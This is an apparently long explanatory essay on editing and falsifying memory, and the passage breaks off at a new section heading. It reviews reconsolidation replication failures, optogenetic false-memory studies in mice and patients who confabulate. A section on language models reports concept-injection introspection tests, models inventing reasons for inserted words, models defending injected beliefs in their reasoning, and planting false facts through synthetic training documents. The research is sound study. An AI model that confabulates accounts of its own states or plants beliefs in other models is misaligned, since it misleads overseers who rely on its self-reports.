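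Matthew Walker and Robert Stickgold replied that the new participants varied more in age and in the time of day they took part, that two of the experiments had used altered instructions, and that other laboratories had replicated the effect. In *Reply to Walker and Stickgold*, Hardwicke and Shanks answered that neither age nor time of day was appreciably related to the results, and that the two experiments with the original instructions had also failed to reproduce the effect. In the supposed replications, people had got slightly better between the second and third days, whereas Walker's participants had got much worse. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only the attempt by Hardwicke's team for this study, and records it as a failure.

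Newer work on motor skills also finds interference that can be explained without reconsolidation. *Susceptibility of consolidated procedural memory to interference* reports that a new task can disturb an established skill whether or not people have just used that skill. *Re-stepping into the same river* attributes the disturbance to competition between the two skills.

Even if the 2003 result had been replicated, it would not have shown a false memory. In the replications, which followed the original method closely, the sequence stayed on the screen while people tapped it, including during the final test, so they could read what to tap. The original result was that people tapped less accurately.

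### A list of objects

Hupbach and her co-authors tested memory that people can put into words. On Monday, 36 students watched an experimenter take 20 objects out of a bag, one at a time, and put them into a blue basket. The students then learned the list. On Wednesday, the same experimenter met 12 of them in the same room, showed them the empty basket and asked, "Do you remember this basket and what we did with it?" The experimenter stopped them if they began to name objects. These 12 then learned 20 new objects. Another 12 learned the new objects in a different room with a different experimenter, and the last 12 had no session on Wednesday.

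On Friday, the students tried to recall Monday's objects. The three groups recalled about the same number, so the reminder had not weakened the original memory. But the reminded students also named many of Wednesday's objects, which the other students rarely did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new students and tested them on Wednesday, straight after the second list, the students rarely named objects from the wrong list. The researchers concluded that Wednesday's objects had become part of the memory of Monday's list, and that this took time.

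The obvious alternative explanation is that the reminded students confused which list each object came from (a failure of source monitoring), since they learned both lists in the same room with the same person. Hupbach and colleagues argue against this because such confusion should also add Monday's objects to recall of Wednesday's list. When they asked other students to recall Wednesday's list on the Friday, the students included only about one of Monday's 20 objects.

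That pattern may not require any change to Monday's trace. The reminded students learned Wednesday's objects with Monday's session on their minds, so they may have linked those objects to both days, while they had linked Monday's objects only to Monday. If so, trying to recall Monday's objects would bring both lists to mind, but trying to recall Wednesday's would mostly bring back Wednesday's list. The delay may not require a change to the trace either. People who have just learned a list can easily tell which objects are on it and leave them out when recalling an earlier one, but may find this harder two days later.

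Later studies have found the effect again, but the clearest repetitions come from the original research group. *When Forgetting Preserves Memory* found it in a control group. In *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation*, students who had deliberately memorised the objects again mixed up the lists more after a reminder. Students who had only come across the objects incidentally mixed up the lists as often without a reminder as with one. This second result does not fit well with the theory that an unrecalled memory should be stable, and the paper raises the possibility that people were confusing sources.

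Researchers have also looked for damage to the original memory, with less success. *Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive* describes three experiments in which people saw pictures of objects, got a reminder of some of them, and then saw other examples of the same kinds of object. When they later had to pick out the originals, the reminder made no difference to accuracy, speed, confidence or whether people felt they recollected the picture. The test did not include the other examples, so it could not have detected the kind of mixing Hupbach found. *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* reports a separate, failed attempt to repeat a German picture-memory study by Wichert's team and lists several other failures.

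Very few of these studies involve people's memories of their own lives. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, had people recall neutral and emotional experiences from their past and then memorise a story. A week later, their memory of the neutral experiences was worse, but their memory of the emotional ones was not. Learning the story without recalling the experiences first had no effect. In another study, reviewed in *Controlling unwanted memories*, St Jacques and Schacter used people's own photographs to remind them of a museum visit and then showed them photographs from a different tour. The review counts the result as support for updating. But showing people plausible pictures of things they did not see is also a standard way to produce a misinformation effect, so it is hard to tell updating from misinformation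 with this design.

Hupbach and her co-authors suggest that reconsolidation may cause the misinformation effect. A misleading question about a road sign also reminds people of the accident, so it could open the memory to change while supplying the false detail. Testing this would require a group that read the false detail without a reminder of the event, which misinformation experiments rarely include.

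### Fear after a reminder

Therapists often treat fears by repeatedly exposing people to the feared thing with no bad result, a procedure called extinction. The fear often comes back later or in a new place, apparently because extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first. In 2009 Monfils and colleagues reported that rats did not regain their fear if they were reminded of it once in the six hours before extinction. They interpreted this as information about safety entering the unstable fear memory.

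In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported the same in people. Participants saw blue and yellow squares, and one colour came with a mild shock to the wrist on 37.5% of its appearances. The next day, all of them saw the squares many times without shocks. One group had seen the shock-linked square once ten minutes earlier, another had seen it six hours earlier, and a third had no reminder. A day later, the researchers measured how much participants' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose when they saw the squares. Fear had returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group. Some participants came back a year later, and the groups showed the same difference after the researchers tried to rekindle the fear.

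Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, set out to repeat the key part of this experiment exactly, comparing a reminder ten minutes before extinction with no reminder. The published rule excluded participants who had not learned the fear, or had not lost it during extinction, but when Chalkia's team applied it, they had to exclude far more people than Schiller's team had. They wrote to Schiller's team, looked at the original data, and found that the actual exclusions had not followed the published rule. In 2018 Schiller and her co-authors published a correction explaining that they had judged each person's responses by eye as the data came in. The correction also gave criteria meant to describe those judgements, but three of the people they had kept failed the criteria and nine of those they had excluded met them.

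Chalkia's team recruited 246 people and, after applying criteria that Schiller's team had confirmed, had 124 left, 62 in each group. A reminder before extinction did not stop the fear from returning. The same laboratory also reanalysed the original data in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers, 2020) and found that the 2010 difference between groups depended entirely on judgements about whom to exclude. Under any consistent rule, fear came back to a similar degree in all the groups. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* found no effect of a reminder with or without exclusions, and reports that a second experiment in the 2010 paper excluded about three-quarters of its participants, leaving 18.

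The other evidence is mixed. Before Chalkia's replication, two further studies from the original laboratory and at least seven from other groups had found an effect, while at least seven had not. None of them copied the 2010 procedure exactly. A Swedish group reported in *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace* that the effect lasted 18 months, but only 19 people contributed usable data. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto found a small to moderate benefit in people and no significant benefit for fear in animals. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which often means that small studies with negative results have gone unpublished. Chalkia's replication was large and followed a plan fixed in advance, so it deserves more weight than the average of the earlier studies.

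### Fear after a drug

Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam gave people propranolol around the time they were reminded of a learned fear. Participants first learned to expect an uncomfortable shock after one picture but not after another. To measure their fear, the researchers played a sudden loud noise while a picture was on the screen and recorded how strongly the muscle around the eye contracted, because frightened people blink harder. In a series of studies, propranolol removed the extra startle, and the reduction was still present a month later. Participants' factual memory remained intact, so they still knew which picture the shock had followed.

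The group also tried to work out which reminders open a memory to change. They proposed that the reminder must contain a surprise, or prediction error, meaning a difference between what the person expects and what happens. A memory that predicts everything correctly needs no updating. Too many surprises would also fail, because the brain would start to learn something new and leave the old memory alone. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt tested this in 2014 by giving the shock on every second showing of the picture, so that people could work out when to expect it. The next day, they showed it without any shocks:

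| Showings without a shock on day 2 | Surprises | Startle on day 3, after propranolol |
|---|---|---|
| One | None, because no shock was due | Unchanged |
| Two | One, at the second showing | Strongly reduced |
| Four | More than one | Unchanged |

This result was impressive because only the middle group changed, as the theory had predicted. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory, repeated the experiment with 91 students, all of whom took 40 milligrams of propranolol. They replaced the original pictures of a spider and a gun with coloured patterns, after people in a pilot study failed to learn the difference between the two pictures. They also told participants that the shock would come every other time.

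The middle group did not differ from the others. But the test was weak, because on the third day no group startled more at the shock-linked pattern than at the safe one. This was mainly because startle at the safe pattern had risen. The two comparison groups should have shown a difference, and without it, comparing the groups could not reveal a loss of fear in the middle group. Still, startle at the shock-linked pattern had not fallen in the middle group, and fear returned in all three groups after some unexpected shocks. Both findings count against an effect.

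The same laboratory had also found no effect of propranolol in an earlier study, *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, whether people received the reminder in the original setting or a new one. The researchers likewise warned that their participants had learned the fear only weakly. Weak learning can't defend the theory against null results indefinitely, but it does make both studies less informative than their sample sizes suggest.

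### When a failure counts against the theory

Defenders of reconsolidation usually explain a negative result by saying the reminder never made the memory unstable. The memory might have been too old or strong, or the reminder too long, short or predictable. In the 2022 study, propranolol lowered blood pressure and heart rate as expected, so Stemerding and her co-authors think the drug worked but the reminder failed to make the memory unstable.

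That may be true, but nobody can check it. Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to tell whether a person's memory has become unstable is to see whether the intervention changed it a day later. A failed experiment therefore doesn't count against the theory, because it can be taken to show only that the memory was not unstable. In 2022 Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten argued that the theory and its limiting conditions are so loosely defined that the theory is almost impossible to refute.

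How much a failed experiment should count against the theory depends on whether researchers commit beforehand to a figure for how often a standard reminder makes a memory unstable. Suppose the figure is half the time. Ignoring false positives and missed effects, one negative result is then about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, and seven independent negative results are 128 times as likely. If defenders can lower the figure to a tenth after the failures, the same seven results are only about twice as likely, so they barely weaken the theory.

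Defenders have made the surprise requirement specific enough to be proved wrong. Hardwicke's team point out that it doesn't fit the published results. Walker's participants practised the old sequence exactly as they had learned it, so the reminder presumably contained no surprise, yet that study had the most dramatic result. Researchers have also reported effects after unsurprising reminders, and have found none after reminders that should have been surprising. Stemerding's team used participants' expectations of a shock as a rough check on whether they had been surprised. People surprised by a missing shock should afterwards have thought shocks less likely, but on average the middle group did not. The 13 members of that group who did lower their expectations showed no more sign of an effect than the 18 who didn't.

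Other proposed conditions have also failed when tested. Some researchers had blamed early failures to repeat Schiller's result on the use of frightening pictures or on the loud noises in startle tests. *Are fear memories erasable?* tested both ideas in two experiments, and fear returned in each. *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* concludes that the known conditions are not enough to explain the failures. Specific claims about when people's memories become unstable can be tested, and they have mostly done badly. The general claim that memories sometimes become unstable is much harder to test in people. A measure of instability that didn't depend on the final result would help more than another experiment of the usual kind.

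### Lost, blocked or added to

Even a reliable effect would not show that the intervention had rewritten the stored memory. *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, by Miller and Matzel, describes a debate, then at least 40 years old, over whether treatments that cause amnesia destroy memories or only make them hard to express. For example, a person who can't recall a name at a party but remembers it on the way home had the name stored all along.

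Some animals recover in the same way. Lattal and Abel found in 2004 that impairments caused by injecting anisomycin after a reminder reversed with time, which should not happen if the drug had prevented the brain from storing the memory again. In one study using a variant of the tapping task, people got worse after a short reminder but recovered within the same test session. Hardwicke's team had planned to look for such a recovery but found no impairment.

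Alfei, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memory Impairments*, extend this to nearly all experimental amnesia. They argue that the right cues can restore most, if not all, lost memories, and that an intervention after learning or after a reminder adds new learning instead of erasing the old. This new learning depends heavily on the cues present at the time. For example, a rat might learn something about the tone while a drug makes it feel unwell, then express the old memory or the new one depending on which situation the test resembles. The account also fits the results from Hupbach's students, who may have formed a second memory linked to Monday while the first stayed unchanged.

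Retrieval accounts are also hard to refute because, as Loftus and her co-authors conceded in 1978, a supporter can always say the cue failed to bring back the original memory. The human experiments don't show that any intervention has rewritten a memory trace rather than blocked it or added a competing one. Animal studies that artificially activate memory traces can test this more directly than studies that use reminders.

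### What changed, and whether anyone asked

The four best-known human findings concern quite different things, and only one is about the content of a memory.

| Original finding | What changed | Factual memory | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues, 2003 | Accuracy in tapping a sequence | Not at issue, since the sequence was on the screen | No effect in four close repetitions |
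| Hupbach and colleagues, 2007 | Which list people assigned objects to | Original objects kept, wrong ones added | Found again, mainly by the same group |
| Schiller and others, 2010 | Skin response to a coloured square | Intact in studies of this kind | No effect among 124 people |
| Sevenster and others, 2014 | Startle at a picture | Intact | No effect among 91 people, with weak comparison groups |

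If the fear studies had replicated, they would have shown that an emotional reaction can be changed without changing the remembered facts. *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* notes that propranolol reduced startle without changing how strongly people expected a shock, and that it remains controversial whether reconsolidation applies to factual memory at all. Attempts to weaken people's real traumatic memories have had little effect.

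The published methods of Hupbach's, Hardwicke's and Stemerding's experiments don't mention asking participants whether they noticed any change, though this would have been easy to ask. A participant in the fear experiments might have found it odd to sit calmly in front of a picture they still expected to be followed by a shock, although few people could notice a slightly weaker blink.

Hupbach's students tried to recall Monday's objects four times in a row, with half a minute of conversation between attempts. The number of wrong objects did not fall from one attempt to the next, and in *When Forgetting Preserves Memory* it rose. Repeated recall evidently didn't help the students rule out the wrong ones, but the experimenter had not told them that there were any, or asked how sure they were of each object. They had been told to recall as many objects as possible, so a student who had doubts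 about the shovel could have named it anyway.

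## Memories and concepts written in directly

Suggestion works through a person's own imagination, and researchers who rely on reminders can't tell whether a memory has become open to change. A more direct method is to find the brain cells that store a memory and control them. Researchers have done this in mice, and something similar in young songbirds. They can also alter the internal state of a language model, which, unlike a mouse, can answer when asked whether it detects anything wrong.

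### Labelling the cells behind a memory

The hippocampus is a brain region that people and animals need for remembering places and events. When a mouse explores a new place, only a small share of the neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, become active. To label those neurons, Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT uses a gene called *c-fos*, which switches on in neurons that have just been active. In the group's specially bred mice, *c-fos* activity also makes a neuron produce a protein that can switch on other genes. The researchers inject the dentate gyrus with a virus that carries one such gene, which codes for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light hits it. They also implant an optical fibre to deliver the light.

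Unrestricted, this would label every neuron that was active at any time. To prevent that, the researchers feed the mice doxycycline, an antibiotic that blocks the switching protein. When they withdraw the drug and put a mouse somewhere new, the neurons that respond to that place start to make channelrhodopsin. Putting the mouse back on doxycycline stops the labelling, and the researchers can later reactivate just those neurons with light. In 2012 Xu Liu and others in the group labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned a fear. *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* reports that shining light on those neurons was enough to bring the fear back.

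### A fear of the wrong place

In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) made mice fear a box where nothing bad had happened to them.

| Day | Place | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box A | Let the mouse explore without shocks, and labelled the active cells |
| 2 | Box B | Gave foot shocks while light reactivated the box A cells |
| 3 and 4 | Box A and an unfamiliar box C | Measured how much the mouse froze, without shocks |

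The mice, only eight in this group, froze significantly more in box A than they had before the shocks, but no more than usual in box C. Six others went through the same steps with a virus that made their cells glow but not respond to light, and they did not come to fear box A. The shocks alone had therefore not made the mice fearful everywhere.

In a second version, 11 mice explored both box A and box C before the shocks, but the light reactivated only the box A cells. These mice came to fear box A but not box C. In other mice, the researchers labelled the box C cells instead, and those mice came to fear box C. Nine mice that received the shocks without the light did not become afraid of box A, and neither did mice that received a shock immediately on entering box B, even with the light on.

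In an apparatus with two chambers, the mice with the false fear also avoided the chamber whose cells the light had reactivated during the shocks, while comparison mice spent equal time in both. In a box they had never seen, the mice froze about 25% of the time when the researchers turned on the light, and stopped when it went off. Recalling the false memory activated the same parts of the amygdala as recalling a real one.

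Adding the false memory also weakened a true one. Mice that received light during the shocks froze less in box B, where the shocks had happened, than mice that received shocks alone. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the two places competed for the association with the shock, as two signals do when an animal encounters them together. The weakened memory might in principle reveal such an edit.

The method failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The cells active in boxes A and C overlapped by about 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, so the light may not have singled out one place. In an earlier experiment, another group used a drug to reactivate labelled cells throughout the forebrain for much longer. Their mice showed the resulting fear only when features of both places were present together. The method has also worked outside the dentate gyrus. *A cortical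 cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* reports a similar false fear, again limited to the correct box, after light reactivated cells in the outer layer of the brain.

### Feelings, smells and songs

In Ramirez's experiment the box and the shock were both real, and only the link between them was false. Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, changed the feeling attached to an existing memory. They labelled cells in the dentate gyrus while male mice either received shocks or had the more pleasant experience of meeting a female. Later they reactivated those cells with light during the opposite experience. Mice that had avoided the light began to seek it, and vice versa.

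The researchers attributed the switch to a change in the strength of the connections between the hippocampus and the amygdala, according to the Japanese research institute RIKEN. When they labelled cells in the amygdala instead, the feeling did not change. They concluded that the hippocampal memory is neutral and can take on either feeling, as Asian Scientist's *Turning Bad Memories Into Good Ones, And Vice Versa?* (2014) explains.

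Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, came closest to creating a memory without any real experience behind it. Acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom, activates a particular cluster of nerve endings in a mouse's olfactory bulb. The team first shone light on that cluster while giving mice a real foot shock, and the mice later avoided the smell, although they had never smelled it before. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* notes that this memory was only half artificial, because the shock was real.

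The team then replaced the shock too, with light on one of two inputs to the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward and aversion. Mice came to avoid or prefer acetophenone depending on which input the light had activated. The main control was timing. In the reward version, ten mice received the two kinds of stimulation together and ten separately, and only the mice that received them together developed a preference. The response was specific to that smell and disappeared when the researchers silenced part of the amygdala. Another mouse study, *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, paired light on a different odour channel with real food and also produced a preference for acetophenone. Mice without the light-sensitive protein did not develop the preference.

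Songbirds store something closer to a model of how to behave. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, often his father's, and then practises until his own matches it. In *How Does Memory Guide Learning?*, Zhao and Roberts (2020) summarise an experiment they published with two colleagues in 2019, in which they used light to control a pathway between two song regions of the brain. The birds grew up to sing syllables whose length depended on how long the light had kept the pathway active. The memory seems to be stored beyond that pathway, and the birds learned only the timing of their song from the light.

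Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues trained mice to follow different rules in different places (*Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, 2026 preprint). When the team reactivated the labelled cells for one place, the mice applied that place's rule, choosing whichever action it required instead of repeating one movement. This is evidence that labelled cells do more than trigger freezing. But the team reactivated an existing memory, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can write a rule in directly.

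### What the animal experiments leave open

These teams supplied false input, and the animal's brain learned from it much as it would from real input. They didn't set the connections between neurons directly, so their method is closer to staging an experience than to altering a stored memory. An editor of an emulated mind might be able to alter the stored memory directly, which these experiments don't test.

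The memories are also simple. A mouse that fears a box has no detailed account of the day it was shocked that could conflict with its other memories. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that the field's main principles come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* points out that it is unclear whether activating cells with light produces the same content as natural recall. A mouse may remember a shock in box A, or it may just feel afraid there.

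A mouse cannot report that a memory seems odd. Its freezing shows that the false memory affects its behavior, but a mouse that felt doubtful and froze to be safe would look the same as one that was certain. Researchers could let animals express doubt, for example by offering a small guaranteed reward for skipping a test, but Ramirez's mice could only freeze, move about or choose a chamber.

Nobody appears to have done anything comparable in people. The method needs genetically altered neurons and a fibre in the brain, and according to The Scientist's 2014 article *Light-Activated Memory Switch*, its use on human memories might be a long way off. The nearest human experiment in *Enhance, delete, incept*, a review of ways to manipulate memory, used ordinary sounds and smells. Researchers played tones to sleeping people while releasing pleasant or unpleasant odours. After waking, they took bigger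 sniffs when they heard the tones that had come with pleasant odours. They had learned the association in their sleep, but through hearing and smell.

### Concepts injected into a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. As it processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has extracted so far. Researchers can read and change these numbers while the model runs, then ask the model whether anything seems wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests of this kind on Claude models, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025.

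Lindsey first recorded the activations produced by a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represented the concept of bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the bread pattern to the model's activations while it answered. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

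Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time across 50 words, at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It often missed weak injections, and very strong ones made its answers incoherent. Injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

Other researchers have since repeated the test on models that anyone can download. Macar, Yang and colleagues tested Google's Gemma in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used models that also process images. The ranges in the table are for injections at different layers.

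| Model | Injections detected | Right concept named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61% | 3.3% | None |

The third row shows that a low detection rate can partly reflect what a model will report. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation pattern behind refusals, Gemma reported far more injections, with some false alarms. They also traced detection to one set of internal features that responds to the injection and suppresses a second set, which otherwise produces the answer "no".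 Models trained only to predict text, and not to act as assistants, claimed injections about as often when there was none as when there was one.

#### What a "yes" is worth

The models are much better at reporting that something is wrong than at identifying what it is. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly but has no access to its content, then makes up an answer. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

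Some yes answers don't reflect detection. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than that, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general tendency to say yes explained the whole effect.

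The critics disagree about what remains after accounting for these biases. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately but asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity and report it. It also cites a model that Rivera and Africa trained specially for the task, which detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but cautions that such training may install a narrow new skill. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports taught models to rely on signals that merely correlate with the state being reported, and that training on deliberately altered states worked better.

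In most of these tests, the model knew that an injection was possible. Detection was worse without that warning. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, which is still a hint. Yes answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Macar and colleagues asked two other models a similar question and got fewer detections and more false alarms than with the full explanation.

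The lack of false alarms is encouraging but doesn't rule out a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing none in 100 trials. At that rate, a search through 1,000 memories, one of them edited, would produce about 30 false alarms and, with a 20% detection rate, would probably miss the edit.

### Why an injected concept is not a stored memory

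An injected concept exists only while researchers add it to the model's activations, whereas a memory trace persists and has its effect when someone recalls it. An injected concept also has no time, place or events attached to it. Most importantly, it does not fit the context. When researchers inject the concept of bread, nobody in the conversation has mentioned bread, and Lindsey suggests that the model may detect activations that depart from what it would expect from the context. A false childhood memory that comes to mind when someone asks about childhood does fit the context.

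Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to editing a memory. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he added the concept of bread to the activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it, much as people defended a choice of photograph they had not made. Adding an unrelated concept, or adding the concept of bread after the reply, did not have this effect. The model seems to have consulted a record of its earlier state, which lasts only as long as the conversation, and editing that record changed its account of what it had intended.

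Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, asked models about injections made earlier in a conversation. An injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer to these questions by up to 39.1 percentage points, but by less than 0.2 points for plain factual questions. Answers to deliberately confusing questions sometimes shifted even more, so the models may have been detecting some general disturbance.

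An edit can also corrupt what a model would use to detect it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered models' internal representations of what the user had asked for. The models defended the false version in their reasoning. Asking them to check themselves did not help, because they had to check against the altered representation. The paper recommends checks from outside the model. Its finding could also mean that the edit corrupted what the models took in, in which case they were accurately reporting a false input.

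Emotional states may be even harder for a model to detect. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a state associated with pain changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could decode the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

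The closest equivalent to a lasting memory in these systems is a false fact stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares ways of putting one there. Editing the weights directly, at least with current techniques, did not produce beliefs that held up when researchers challenged them. Training the model on invented documents that treated the fact as true worked much better, and plausible facts often survived when the model examined them critically. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more fragile. Training on these documents resembles hearing the same false claim from many sources, but it gave the model a belief about the world rather than a memory of an event in its own past.

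## Confabulation after brain injury

The word "confabulate", which some researchers now apply to language models, comes from the study of brain damage. In the late nineteenth century the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff noticed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia gave detailed accounts of things that had never happened. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) defines confabulation as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with a person's history, background, present situation or future. A patient can therefore confabulate about the future as well as the past, for example by planning to go to a job he left years ago.

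Confabulating patients believe what they say, unlike liars, who know the truth and hide it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* mentions the nickname "honest lying" for confabulation. The patients usually have no doubts, so they also differ from people who know they are guessing. Someone with a delusion, such as believing that the police are following him, is also sincere, but a delusion need not concern the past and doesn't depend on memory loss. Ordinary false memories are more like confabulation, but study participants who came to falsely remember getting lost in a shop knew what year it was and where they were, while patients with severe confabulation often know neither.

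A confabulation may not have to be false, according to *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*. For example, a patient might say he had breakfast with his wife, because he did so every day for decades. If she happened to visit that morning and eat with him, his statement would be true even if he remembered nothing of the meal.

### Wrong answers and beliefs that patients act on

Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which patients produce when questioned or given a memory test, from spontaneous ones, which they produce without prompting. Many researchers thought spontaneous confabulation was a more severe form of the same disorder. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod tested this idea in 16 patients with severe amnesia at a clinic in Bern (*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, 1996).

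They measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words that patients produced when recalling a word list. Healthy people produce about one. Spontaneous confabulation is harder to establish, because an examiner can never be sure of not having prompted a story. The researchers therefore counted it only if a patient had acted on a story at least once. A man who said he was going to address parliament would qualify only if he did something about it, such as packing his suitcase. Six patients qualified. These four cases show every combination:

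| Patient | Cause of amnesia | Wrong words | Acted on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 58 | Ruptured aneurysm | 0 | Yes |
| Woman, 62 | Small stroke | 65 | Yes |
| Woman, 42 | Hit by a car | 37 | No |
| Man, 48 | Cardiac arrest | 1 | No |

The 42-year-old knew where she was, soon managed her daily activities by herself, and never confabulated in conversation. Most of her wrong words came from other tests, some of which she had taken days earlier. Across the group, patients who produced more wrong words also tended to recall more of the right ones. Schnider and colleagues suggest that provoked errors are a side effect of searching widely in a poor memory. Healthy people also produce false details when pressed about an event they remember badly, so this kind of error may not need a special explanation.

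A later study of 29 amnesic patients, *Forms of confabulation* (2012), again found that wrong words in memory tests were unrelated to the other forms. But the division into two types leaves out the many patients who give false answers in conversation, some quite elaborate, and never act on them. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, calls these momentary confabulations and treats the ones that patients act on as a special subtype. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* notes that some specialists doubt that provoked and spontaneous confabulations are distinct.

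### Causes

Korsakoff's patients had what doctors now call Korsakoff syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking, damages structures deep in the brain, including the mammillary bodies and part of the thalamus. Confabulation also often follows a burst aneurysm (a weak spot that balloons outwards) on the anterior communicating artery, which joins the two arteries that supply the front of the brain. The rupture can destroy the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes above the eyes, and the neighbouring basal forebrain. Head injuries and brain inflammation can do similar damage.

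Schnider superimposed the brain lesions of 14 patients who had been confused about reality for weeks or months, and the lesions overlapped most at the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex, near the midline. The 62-year-old in the table had lost only a small bundle of fibres connecting the thalamus to that region. However, Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain areas where damage has led to some form of confabulation. Only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal lesion develop lasting confusion about reality, and nobody knows why.

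### Two patients

A 58-year-old woman came to a clinic in Bern four weeks after surgeons had clipped her burst aneurysm. In memory tests, she was usually astonished to hear that she had just studied a list of words, but she never recalled words that were not on it. On the ward, however, she confabulated constantly. She did not think she was in a hospital, and described how she had arranged the several rooms she believed she had there. She walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room. Once she left in the middle of a test, saying that her children were on the terrace and needed watching. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed.

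All her children were adults, and the "baby" was over 30. Staff could not convince her of this, and she got upset whenever they told her. Amnesia would explain why she forgot each correction, but not why she rejected it while hearing it. She did not improve, and after four months she moved to a closed unit.

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch described the other patient, a 62-year-old man known as HW, who had widespread damage to his frontal lobes but little or none to his temporal lobes. In an interview published in Moscovitch (1989), HW said he had been in the hospital since the day before, which he gave as 30 September 1987, although it was May. He said he had been married for about four months and had four children, then laughed and added, "Not bad for 4 months." He gave the ages of the eldest and youngest as 32 and 22, which was roughly right. When the interviewer asked how he had got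 four children in four months, he laughed again and said that he and his wife had adopted them.

HW had been married for 30 years, and the children were his own. *Stranger than Fiction*, which retells the case, calls his claim about the marriage a primary confabulation. It calls his claim that the children were adopted a secondary confabulation, meaning a further false claim that defends the first.

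HW noticed the contradiction before anyone pointed it out, so he had made the slower check against other knowledge without help. He then kept the false claim and gave up something true to accommodate it, which shows that a person can notice that two beliefs conflict without knowing which one to drop.

### Why patients believe their confabulations

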